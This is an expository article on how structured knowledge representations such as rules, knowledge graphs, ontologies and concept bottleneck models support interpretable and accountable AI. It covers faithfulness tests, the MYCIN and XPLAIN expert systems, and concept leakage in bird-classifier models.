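# Structured knowledge representations as a route to interpretable and accountable AI

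## Structured representations and the tests an explanation must pass

A structured knowledge representation holds information as separate, named parts with defined relations between them. Rules, knowledge graphs, ontologies and logical formulas are long-established forms, and a newer one is a layer of named concepts inside a neural network. Most current AI systems instead compute with long lists of unlabelled numbers, and their developers usually cannot say what a given number stands for. People can read a rule or a labelled fact, so many researchers expect systems that reason through explicit structure to be easier to understand and hold to account. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, list accountability among the things ontologies contribute to a system.

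The hope that structured knowledge can make AI interpretable is nearly as old as the field. Many early AI programs were expert systems, which drew conclusions by applying rules. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) describes how these programs could explain a conclusion by listing the rules they had applied. Deep learning, which fits the numbers inside a network to large amounts of data, later took over much of AI, and its models produced no such list. Meanwhile, structured representations spread through data management. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the term to at least 1972 but dates its modern use to 2012, when Google announced its own knowledge graph. Amazon, Microsoft, LinkedIn and others followed. Researchers now combine deep learning with structured knowledge, for example by letting a language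 model look up stored facts, or by training a network to base its predictions on concepts that people have named.

### The forms of structure

A rule joins a condition to a conclusion. A lender's program might contain the rule "if the applicant has missed three payments in the past year, refuse the loan". Anyone can read it, object to it and change the three to a four. When a program chains several rules, the ordered list of rules it used is a trace of its reasoning.

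A triple, such as (Santiago, capital of, Chile), records one fact as an entity, a relation and another entity. A knowledge graph is a store of such triples, with the entities as nodes and the relations as labelled edges between them. Hogan and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is disputed, but theirs is broad enough for most uses. They define a knowledge graph as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world. General statements, such as "all capitals are cities", need something more expressive than a single edge. A program can use them to derive new facts, such as that Santiago is a city. *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2024) gives another derivation: Alice works at XYZ Corp, XYZ Corp is in New York, so Alice works in New York. Each step is easy to read, but the conclusion may be false, since Alice may work for the firm from another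 city. A graph represents incomplete information by leaving out an edge, so a reader who finds no start date for a festival learns only that nobody has recorded one.

An ontology supplies the vocabulary for stating such facts and the constraints on that vocabulary. Confalonieri and Guizzardi use a small university as their example. Its general axioms are that every researcher is a person with a PhD and that every professor is a researcher with a tenured position. Its particular facts are that Bob is a researcher, that Mike is a professor, and that Mike supervises Bob. From these a program can derive that Mike has a PhD, although nobody entered that fact. The ontology also declares supervision asymmetric, so if someone adds that Bob supervises Mike, the program can report a contradiction. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) calls the result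 of such reasoning a deductive closure, meaning the graph plus everything that follows from it under the ontology. In practice, knowledge graphs and ontologies differ mostly in emphasis. A knowledge graph consists chiefly of data about individual things, often in huge numbers, while its ontology is a schema with comparatively few axioms, as *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) explains.

A consistency check cannot establish that Mike is a professor, because the program only compares symbols with other symbols. It cannot check grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing it is supposed to denote.

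A logical formula states a claim in a notation with exact rules of inference. In first-order logic the axiom about researchers becomes:

∀x (Researcher(x) → Person(x) ∧ ∃y (HasTitle(x, y) ∧ PhD(y)))

The formula means that for anything x, if x is a researcher, then x is a person and holds some PhD as a title. This notation removes ambiguity. More expressive logics capture more of what people mean, but for many of them, either no procedure finds every valid conclusion or the procedure takes impractically long. Many ontology designers therefore work in description logics, a family of languages that limit what a formula can express so that reasoning stays feasible.

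*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a variable inside the model paired with a description for people. The variable helps produce the output, and an operator can change it. The description consists of a short label such as "sports", a one-sentence definition and a set of characteristic words. The program executes the text of a rule directly, but with a concept it computes with the variable's numerical value, so the description is a claim about that number and may be wrong. A concept bottleneck is a layer of such concepts through which a prediction is meant to pass.

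An ordinary neural network represents what it has learned only as numbers. A language model turns each position in a text into a vector h, its hidden state, and scores a candidate next word y by the formula ℓ = h · W, where W is a list of weights belonging to y. It multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the products. This arithmetic is open to inspection, but the individual numbers have no stable meaning. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes units that encode several unrelated features at once. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network's vectors hold more learned directions than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap.

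### Built in or recovered afterwards

Engineers can build structure into a model before training or look for it in an existing model. Gao and colleagues count structure as built in if the model's interpretable components lie on the path of computation, so that changing a component directly changes the output. A post-hoc explanation comes from a method that played no part in the training.

Post-hoc methods work on models people already use, but nothing in a model's training makes it match the explanations they produce. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained to read some property off the hidden state, such as whether a loan applicant has missed payments. A highly accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the model may not use it, as Madsen and colleagues point out. They raise a different problem for sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks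 that re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Autoencoders that start from different random seeds produce different dictionaries for the same model, and it is hard to see why any one of them should count as the model's own vocabulary. Some post-hoc work avoids part of this criticism by altering an internal component and measuring the effect on the output. Gao and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence of faithfulness, although the findings are so fine-grained that they rarely add up to an account of the model's overall behaviour.

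Building structure into a model has its own drawbacks. A bottleneck may discard information the task needs, and a model that must use human categories may lose some of its power. To compensate, designers often add a side channel that carries information around the named concepts. Gao and colleagues still class these hybrids as built-in designs, so the classification does not show how much of a prediction passes through the named concepts.

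*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats "inherently interpretable" as a claim that must be verified. Its example is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights some words in its input more heavily than others. Several researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation because they are part of the computation and anyone can display them, but later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning. A design that exposes its parts therefore needs the same tests as an explanation produced by a separate method.

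### Readable, faithful, accountable

People who call a system transparent may mean that it is readable, that its explanation is faithful, or that its operator is accountable. A system is readable if a person can follow its representation or explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system actually reached its output. An operator is accountable if someone must explain a decision on demand, others can check and contest the explanation, and someone corrects the errors that come to light.

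A readable explanation may not be faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component learns to imitate justifications by people and then writes its own in fluent prose. Such text can be highly convincing, but nothing ties it to the computation that produced the answer. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. An obviously useless explanation would do less harm there. A complete printout of a network's weights and arithmetic, by contrast, would be perfectly faithful, but no one could read it.

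Faithfulness does not bring accountability either. A lender could publish the exact calculation behind every refusal and still employ nobody to hear complaints. Ibáñez, Domingue and colleagues note in *Trust, Accountability, and Autonomy in Knowledge Graph-Based AI for Self-Determination* that programs can already check data processing against machine-readable policies. They then ask what happens when a provider does not comply, and how far technology can go in holding the provider to account. Part of any answer must be institutional, because a record of a violation has no effect until someone with authority acts on it.

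The technical part is also less complete than the reputation of knowledge graphs suggests. *Responsible AI with LLMs*, a 2025 keynote by Hertling, argues for knowledge graphs partly because their maintainers can attach a source to every triple. Hertling concedes that few graphs besides Wikidata, the volunteer-built public one, do this, even though a standard for it exists, and that many triple databases keep no audit log that an operator could use to investigate a wrong entry. If a system refuses someone a loan because of a false triple, a faithful explanation will cite that triple, but without a source or a log the applicant still cannot learn where the error came from.

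A faithful explanation also describes the model, not the world. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) make this point against scientists who explain a predictive model and treat the explanation as a discovery about nature. A model is reliable when its predictions match the outcomes, and an explanation is faithful when it matches the model. Oh and Jin argue that even if both matches were perfect, the model might predict outcomes correctly through a process different from nature's. Such an explanation can suggest hypotheses, which then need outside evidence.

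### Six tests on a refused loan

In the older and looser sense, an explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition in the literature they surveyed. Researchers had devised their own tests, which rested on unstated assumptions, such as that the parts of an input contribute to the output independently. In many papers, they used these tests only to find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. Because every explanation is a simplification, a counterexample nearly always exists, so Jacovi and Goldberg called for a graded standard for judging when a method is faithful enough.

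Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs define an "inherently interpretable" model by conditions precise enough to measure. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model trained to predict through labelled concepts, and in *About us* it calls itself a product-focused research company with the goal of building interpretable AI systems. This is one group's definition, and the company gains if its own model can satisfy it. The conditions are still worth adopting because outsiders can apply them to any system, including Steerling-8B.

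In an invented example, a lender's model gives an applicant 2 points for stable income, takes away 3 for missed payments and adds a residual of 0.5, which is not attributed to any named factor. The total is −0.5, and the lender refuses anyone below zero. The explanation is the list of these three numbers.

**Nativeness.** The variables in the explanation must be part of the computation that produces the output. If the model adds these three numbers to get its score, the explanation passes. It fails if the model computes −0.5 another way and a separate program estimates the contributions afterwards, even if the estimates look sensible.

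**Agreement.** The explanation must predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. Agreement requires |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the output, Δ̂ is the change the explanation implies, and ξ is a tolerance the tester states in advance. In the loan case, the explanation predicts that removing the missed payments will raise the score by 3, to 2.5, which is a comfortable approval. Suppose someone removes them and runs the model again, and the score rises by only 0.4, to −0.1. The applicant would still be refused, and the gap of 2.6 between the predicted and observed changes would fail the test on any sensible tolerance.

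A correct sum can give a wrong prediction because "removing the missed payments" can mean two different operations. An engineer can set the −3 to zero in the final addition and leave the other two numbers alone, in which case the score must rise by exactly 3. Or someone can delete the missed payments from the application and rerun the whole model. The contributions are not independent, so the other numbers can change too. Without a payment history, the model might no longer credit the applicant with a stable income, so that the 2 falls to 0 and the residual falls from 0.5 to −0.1. The score would then rise by only 0.4. Madsen and colleagues state that an additive bottleneck gives exact agreement, with ξ = 0. This follows from arithmetic for edits to the terms of the sum, but the applicant wants to know what happens when the model is rerun. The paper's definition makes every claim relative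 to a stated family of interventions, and a claim of agreement means little unless that family is specified.

**Validity.** The test must use only the kinds of changes that training prepared the model for. If every application in the training data had a payment history, the rise of 0.4 when the history is blank may show only how the model behaves on inputs unlike any it was trained on. Madsen and colleagues meet this condition for inputs by training the model on texts with words masked out, so that it is used to missing words. For concepts, they require edits to stay within the range of values that the model normally produces. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) has a similar rule. It calls a claim about a model directly verifiable when running the model on some concrete input settles whether the claim is true, but it marks a result inconclusive if the edited input describes an impossible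 state or if the edit alters several factors at once. An application with no missed payments and an account in default would be one such input. The result of an invalid change is therefore weak evidence for or against the explanation.

Nativeness, agreement and validity make up what Madsen and colleagues call causal faithfulness, which means that the explanation names variables that produce the output and correctly predicts what changing them does. A separate property, semantic faithfulness, concerns the words attached to those variables and includes interpretation and coverage.

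**Interpretation.** The human description of a variable must match what the variable represents. For example, a variable labelled "stable income" may also rise with the applicant's age or the wealth of the neighbourhood. The explanation would still correctly predict the effect of changing that variable, but it would mislead anyone who relied on the label. Madsen and colleagues describe a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. This fault, called leakage, is a known weakness of classifiers that base their decisions on named concepts. A related fault is the reasoning shortcut, in which a model gives correct answers that are consistent with its rules, but its concepts represent the wrong things.

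Interpretation is the hardest of the five conditions to test, and the new definition is in tension with older work on how to test it. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of any evaluation of faithfulness, arguing that people can judge only whether an explanation is convincing. Madsen and colleagues need human judgement because the condition concerns meaning, so they ask whether people can independently recognise a concept from its characteristic evidence. This is stricter than asking whether a ready-made label sounds reasonable, but it would still miss some leakage. Everyone on a panel could agree that a variable means "stable income" because all the evidence they saw concerned income, even though the variable also encoded the applicant's age.

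**Coverage.** The named variables must account for at least a stated fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation must report the rest as a residual. The definition does not say how to compute the fraction. A simple signed share does not work here, because the named factors sum to −1 and the score is −0.5, which would make their share 200 per cent. Counting each contribution by absolute size gives (2 + 3) / (2 + 3 + 0.5) = 5/5.5, or about 0.91. The metric that Madsen and colleagues use for their own model adds the labelled contributions before taking the absolute value, which gives 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67, for the same loan. With a threshold of 0.8, the explanation would pass when contributions are counted by absolute size but fail under Madsen and colleagues' metric. Even a small residual can change the decision. If the named factors had summed to −0.3, the same residual of 0.5 would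 have turned a refusal into an approval.

Because ξ and ζ are adjustable, the definition comes close to the graded standard that Jacovi and Goldberg wanted. It is also open to abuse, since almost any model can qualify under a loose tolerance and a low threshold. A developer who calls a model interpretable in this sense should state both numbers, along with the kind of change tested and the method of counting. Madsen and colleagues use the term for a guarantee about specified questions, and do not take it to mean that people understand the whole model.

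**Usefulness.** A sixth test, from outside their definition, is whether people who have to detect or contest an error can do so better with the explanation than without it. *GFGE* (2026) distinguishes what an analyst can inspect in a model from what the recipient of an explanation can understand, and treats benefit to users as something to evaluate separately from fidelity. One explanation is unlikely to serve every recipient. In an example from Chari and colleagues, a physician wants to know how an unusual treatment recommendation fits the known biology, the patient needs more basic information about the condition, and a hospital administrator may be looking for signs of bias.

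Passing this test does not show that an explanation would pass the other five. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions improve. Judged only by users' performance, this system would look successful, even though everything it highlights is irrelevant to what the model did.

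An explanation can also pass the other five tests without being useful. Suppose that the missed payments in the loan case belong to another person with the same name. "Missed payments: −3" may be native, accurate, well labelled and part of an explanation with high coverage. The applicant, who has missed no payments, will at least suspect a mistake, but needs the dates, the accounts and the name of whoever reported them to prove it. To test usefulness directly, researchers could plant such errors in a set of decisions, give the explanations to only some participants, and count both the errors each group caught and the correct decisions each group disputed.

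## MYCIN: a medical adviser that explained itself by its rules

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. Researchers at Stanford University began developing it in 1972, first for bacterial infections of the blood and later for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Doctors often have to treat these infections before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work out which organisms were likely and recommend drugs against them. Its designers expected doctors to reject advice they could not question, so they planned from the start to have the program explain its advice.

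### From a goal back to a question

MYCIN's developers obtained its rules from medical specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives rule 9 as an example: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and is a coccus (round), there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is Neisseria, a genus that includes a common cause of meningitis. In the program, the second condition is the expression (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS), which a template turns into an English sentence about the organism's shape. The developers composed every rule from a library of 60 such building blocks, so a few templates could translate them all.

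Rule 9's conclusion has a certainty factor of 0.8, which measures how strongly to believe it if the rule's conditions definitely hold. Evidence from several rules accumulates. In one consultation the doctor suggested the bacterium E. coli with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules then raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. These numbers are not ordinary probabilities, so 0.8 does not mean "80 per cent likely". The certainties of MYCIN's eight candidates for that single organism add up to 2.51, whereas the probabilities of rival answers cannot add up to more than 1. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, also says that the factors in rules about causes generally mix probability with a judgement of costs and benefits.

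MYCIN reasoned by backward chaining, starting from a goal and looking for rules that could settle it. Each unknown condition in those rules became a new goal, and if no rule could settle it, the program asked the doctor. To identify an organism, for instance, MYCIN tried rule 3, which required the organism's category. Rule 37 could supply the category, but one of its conditions was that the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. No rule could establish that, so MYCIN asked the doctor in question 15 of the consultation.

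### Asking why and how

Instead of answering question 15, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and displayed rule 37 with the conditions it had already established: the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient had also caught it outside hospital, the rule gave evidence of strength 0.8 that it belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli. A second WHY moved the explanation up one level, to rule 3 and the organism's identity.

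The HOW command traced the reasoning in the other direction. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, it cited rule 27, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). When the doctor asked the same about the gram stain result, it displayed "You said so" and the question number.

MYCIN answered WHY and HOW questions from a record it built as it worked. For each goal, this tree-shaped record listed the question asked or the rules tried, whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. The program moved up the tree to answer WHY and down it to answer HOW, and translated the code that had run into English. The explanation therefore passes the test of nativeness, since the rules it names are the ones that produced the conclusion. However, the explanation routines did not read the code of the interpreter that applied the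 rules. Programmers had written the interpreter's behaviour into these routines by hand, so a later change to the interpreter could have made some explanations wrong.

A trace like this could help a doctor find a mistake. In a consultation that Clancey reproduces, question 23 asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor answers no. One rule concludes that the patient's immune system is not suppressed, and another concludes from this that the patient has not received steroids. MYCIN gives both conclusions a certainty of 1.0 and never asks about steroids directly. A doctor who had forgotten that the patient had received steroids could ask afterwards whether the program had considered them, and follow the trace back to question 23.

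### The blinded test of its advice

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared the program with doctors on ten cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose difficult cases from a county hospital's records, with at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The eight were five faculty specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. The treatment each patient had received at the hospital made a tenth set of prescriptions.

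Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, which the researchers had put into random order and a uniform format. The judges did not know who had written each prescription, or that one prescriber was a computer program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

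| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
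| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, against a faculty average of 55.5 per cent, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The ten prescribers differed significantly (p < 0.01), but they included a student who scored 30 per cent, so this does not establish that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The result does support the view that it prescribed about as well as they did. MYCIN also prescribed drugs sparingly. Like MYCIN, the hospital's doctors had never missed a treatable organism, but in six of the eight cases where they gave two or three drugs, one drug or none would have been enough.

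Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small number, and several of MYCIN's developers co-wrote the paper. The judges also disagreed with one another. In one case, four judges chose penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. The judges rated only prescriptions, so the study did not test whether MYCIN's explanations helped anyone.

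### What the rules left out

MYCIN gave good advice and its rules were readable, so it seemed that it could also teach. Clancey worked on GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students, and was surprised by how little the explanation facility could help them. The rules left out the medical reasons behind them and the strategy for applying them.

A short rule in MYCIN forbade the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that the rule puzzled him enough to write an essay in April 1975 on why it was so difficult to understand. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason and could reach the right decision without it, because the reason is the same for every child. The omission matters in the unusual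 case of a child with a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline will treat, because a doctor who has only the rule cannot tell whether it allows an exception. Knowing the reason would let the doctor decide that treating the infection justifies staining the child's teeth.

The strategy was harder to see, because the developers had expressed it through the order and choice of conditions. Rule 535 links alcoholism to two possible causes of bacterial meningitis. Its early conditions require first that the infection be meningitis, then that the meningitis be bacterial. MYCIN worked through conditions in order, so it moved from the general diagnosis to the specific one, but the rule didn't include the reason for this order. Another condition requires the patient to be over 17. It reflects an assumption that children are not alcoholics and spares the doctor a pointless question, but a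 reader could mistake it for a medical claim that alcoholism is a risk only in adults.

The order of MYCIN's questions sometimes had no medical reason. In one consultation, it asked about brain surgery, then crowded living conditions, then alcoholism, because the relevant rules were numbered 511, 533 and 535 and the interpreter tried them in numerical order. A student who looked for medical sense in that sequence would have learned something false.

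MYCIN treated WHY as a request for the rule that needed the information and the goal that rule served, and it reported both accurately. A doctor or student who asks why may instead want to know whether the rule is sound, and MYCIN had no information with which to answer that. Its trace could match the computation exactly and still fail to justify the advice, because the justification was never part of the computation.

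Clancey reports that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or justified them slowly and tentatively, so the missing reasons were not simply steps that the specialists had skipped when they dictated the rules. A justification also has no natural stopping point. The one for tetracycline can continue down to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, and how much of it satisfies a listener depends on what the listener already knows. A reason can also be satisfying without being true. Medical students had long learned that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited this explanation, but it still worked as a memory aid.

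### XPLAIN: generating the program from its reasons

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, found the same gap in an MIT program that advised on digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat but is toxic at doses only a little higher than the useful one. The program could report that if a patient's blood calcium was above 10, it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. It could not give the reason, and it mixed such steps with bookkeeping of no interest to a doctor. Swartout compares programs of this kind to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. Programmers could have attached a written reason to each step, but someone might later change the code without updating the text.

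He therefore wrote a program, XPLAIN, that generated major parts of the adviser from two bodies of knowledge and recorded how it did so. A domain model held causal facts about the heart and the drug. A set of domain principles held general methods of treatment, such as one for anticipating the toxic effects of a drug. To apply this principle, XPLAIN searched the model for any finding that could combine with a high level of the drug to cause something dangerous. For each match, it wrote a step that lowered the dose if the patient had the finding.

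For digitalis, the search matched high calcium and low potassium. Like digitalis, each makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. The combination can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat. For a patient with both findings, XPLAIN checked in the model that neither caused the other, since otherwise the adviser would lower the dose twice for one underlying problem. It also checked that having both was worse than having one. It then placed the two dose reductions in sequence and required each to multiply the dose by a number below one, because repeated subtraction could have produced a negative dose.

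When a doctor asked the new adviser why it needed the potassium level, it described this causal chain and said it would lower the dose if potassium was low. The explanation came from the record of how XPLAIN had generated that step, so it was as closely tied to the program as MYCIN's traces were to its rules.

XPLAIN's justifications were only as good as its model, however, and they explained why the dose should be reduced but not by how much. XPLAIN asked its developer for any numerical weights it needed. It also did not deal with misunderstood terms. In informal trials of the earlier adviser, one participant did not know how to answer a question about whether the patient's kidney function was "stable", because the function was abnormal but not changing. Swartout supports his claim of better explanations with examples, which clearly show the improvement but do not measure whether doctors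 caught more errors.

### The cost of writing knowledge by hand

People had to write everything that these programs could explain. MYCIN's meningitis rules drew on specialists' experience, published series of cases and hundreds of patient records from three hospitals, and the developers had to keep revising them as medicine changed. For one of the ten test cases, the rules already included the recommended drug combination, which had so far appeared only in recent journals. But Clancey reports that people other than the original authors found the rules hard to modify, partly because the purpose of a condition was often unrecorded. Because XPLAIN separated facts from methods, some later work would take less effort. Most of its principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis could serve for any drug, although someone would still have to write a causal model for each drug.

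Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to record everyday common sense in formal terms, was the most ambitious attempt to do this work once for everybody. It continues today, but few AI systems use it. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, attribute this partly to its restrictive ownership, since the public version contained only a small fraction of the whole. Drawing on a workshop of more than 50 researchers, they propose an open-source collection under a nonprofit foundation, divided into modules that engineers could install as easily as any other software package. Each formal statement would come with its source and the context in which it holds. The source for the tetracycline rule could lead a doctor to the evidence about children's teeth, but a program would still need that reason in formal terms to work out when to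 make an exception.

Chaudhri and colleagues want to end the reliance on teams of knowledge engineers. They suggest that language models could draft formal statements from documents and interview experts, while people check the results. This would move much of the human work from writing to checking, but checking would still require someone who knows both the subject and the notation. Such people may be hard to find, since Chaudhri and colleagues also report a steady decline in academic posts in knowledge representation and in the number of students choosing the field.

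## A bird classifier that decides through named concepts

MYCIN's developers had to write down both the findings a doctor should look for and the rules that led from them to a conclusion. A concept bottleneck model learns both steps from examples, so people only have to choose the concepts and label them in the examples. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for deep learning and tested it on identifying birds in photographs and grading arthritis in knee X-rays. The bird photographs became the field's usual test, used in 72 of the 123 papers on such models that Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed in *Measuring What Matters*.

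### From photograph to concepts to species

The collection, called CUB, holds 11,788 photographs of 200 species. An image network g turns a photograph x into 112 scores, one for each concept, such as black wings or a curved beak. A second function f multiplies these scores by learned weights and adds the results to get a score for each species. The prediction is f(g(x)), so f never receives the photograph. A user can list the concepts that contributed most to a prediction, as in the loan example, though 112 scores may be more than anyone can usefully check.

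Training reduces two losses, which are measures of error. The concept loss compares the 112 scores with labels from people, and the task loss compares the predicted species with the true one. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts while f learns to identify species from the correct concept labels, and engineers connect the two afterwards. In sequential training, f learns from g's predicted scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

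task loss + λ × (sum of the concept losses)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose middle layer has no reliable labels. Joint training lets g shift the concept scores in whatever way helps f, which raises accuracy but also weakens the link between a score and its name.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
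| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe added afterwards) |

The joint model's accuracy was within 2.4 points of a standard network's, and on the X-rays the bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the standard one. Koh and colleagues also pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network then misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds, against 48 to 50 per cent for the bottleneck models. An attribute such as black wings occurs in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which made the backgrounds less useful to g for predicting the attribute.

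### Correcting a concept by hand

The bottleneck also lets a user correct the model while it is in use. If a radiologist decides that what the model scored as a bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that score, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's concept scores with the true values from the data. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the part was visible. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups were corrected. They call the bird results optimistic because the simulation assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

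Skirzyński and colleagues tested imperfect corrections on pictures of fictional robots, which a known rule sorts into two types by body parts. With the right concepts, a bottleneck model was 84.5 per cent accurate before correction and 92.0 per cent after, while an ordinary network reached 88 per cent. They then compared a simulated expert with a language model that was given the pictures. Each answered about 80 per cent of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's answers produced 42 per cent of the possible gain and the language model's only 11 per cent. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

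Corrections can also reduce people's work. In a second task, models checked completed Sudoku boards and passed doubtful ones to a person. At a target accuracy of 99 per cent, a bottleneck model with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks could decide 79.8 per cent of boards alone, compared with 2.6 per cent for an ordinary network. When a person verified up to three concepts on each doubtful board, the bottleneck model's share rose to 84.0 per cent. This task suits the design unusually well because the 27 concepts completely determine the answer.

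In Koh and colleagues' experiments, independent training gave the best results once every concept had been corrected. Its f had been trained on true concept labels, so corrected values were the same kind of input. One joint X-ray model, trained with a very small λ, did slightly worse when given the true concepts. Its f must have been using information in the scores other than the concepts they were named after.

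### How a wing score can carry a species

Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally likely species that both have black wings. Identifying the species takes one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The true label, "black wings: yes", is the same for both species, so it provides 0 bits. Now suppose the model outputs 0.91 for every bird of the first species and 0.99 for every bird of the second. Its concept accuracy is perfect because both scores count as "yes". But the score also carries the full 1 bit, so f can identify the species correctly every time by checking whether the score is above 0.95.

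This is leakage. The explanation shown to the user is "black wings", which is true of both birds and so cannot be a reason for choosing between them. If a birdwatcher correctly confirms that the wings are black and the program sets the score to 1, f will output the second species every time, and accuracy will fall from 100 to 50 per cent. The model fails only on interpretation. Its explanation would still pass the test of nativeness, since f really uses the score, and it would correctly predict the effect of editing that score. Coverage would also look complete, because no part of the prediction lies outside the named concepts.

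Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use two measures of leakage from earlier work. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a concept's score gives about the answer:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the true label of concept i, ĉᵢ is the model's score for it, and y is the species. I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another, and H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the species. For the two birds, this gives (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

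Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two scores give about each other:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) × H(ĉⱼ)))

Subtracting I(cᵢ; cⱼ) allows for concepts that really occur together. Suppose that only the second species has a long tail and that the model scores tails correctly. The true wing label gives no information about the tail, but the wing score predicts the tail score perfectly. Each score takes two equally likely values, so the result is (1 − 0)/√(1 × 1) = 1.

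Moreau and colleagues show a similar pattern in a model that sorts news articles. Early in training, its score for "athletic performance" was highest for sports articles. But the score also differed consistently between articles on food, music and technology, even though athletics should not distinguish these topics.

### Attempts to close the gap

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the training objective. The concept loss requires each score to contain information about its concept, but nothing prevents the score from containing other information too. For example, a score's sign could show whether the wings are black while its decimal places encode the rest of the photograph.

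The same gap makes correction by hand ambiguous. When a user says "yes", the program has to choose a value for f, and many different values have meant "yes". The usual function for turning raw scores into probabilities reaches 1 only at an infinite raw score, so engineers often use the 95th percentile of the raw scores seen in training instead. In the two-bird example, probabilities of 0.91 and 0.99 correspond to raw scores of about 2.3 and 4.6. The 95th percentile is 4.6, so the program would again classify every bird that gets a "yes" as the second species.

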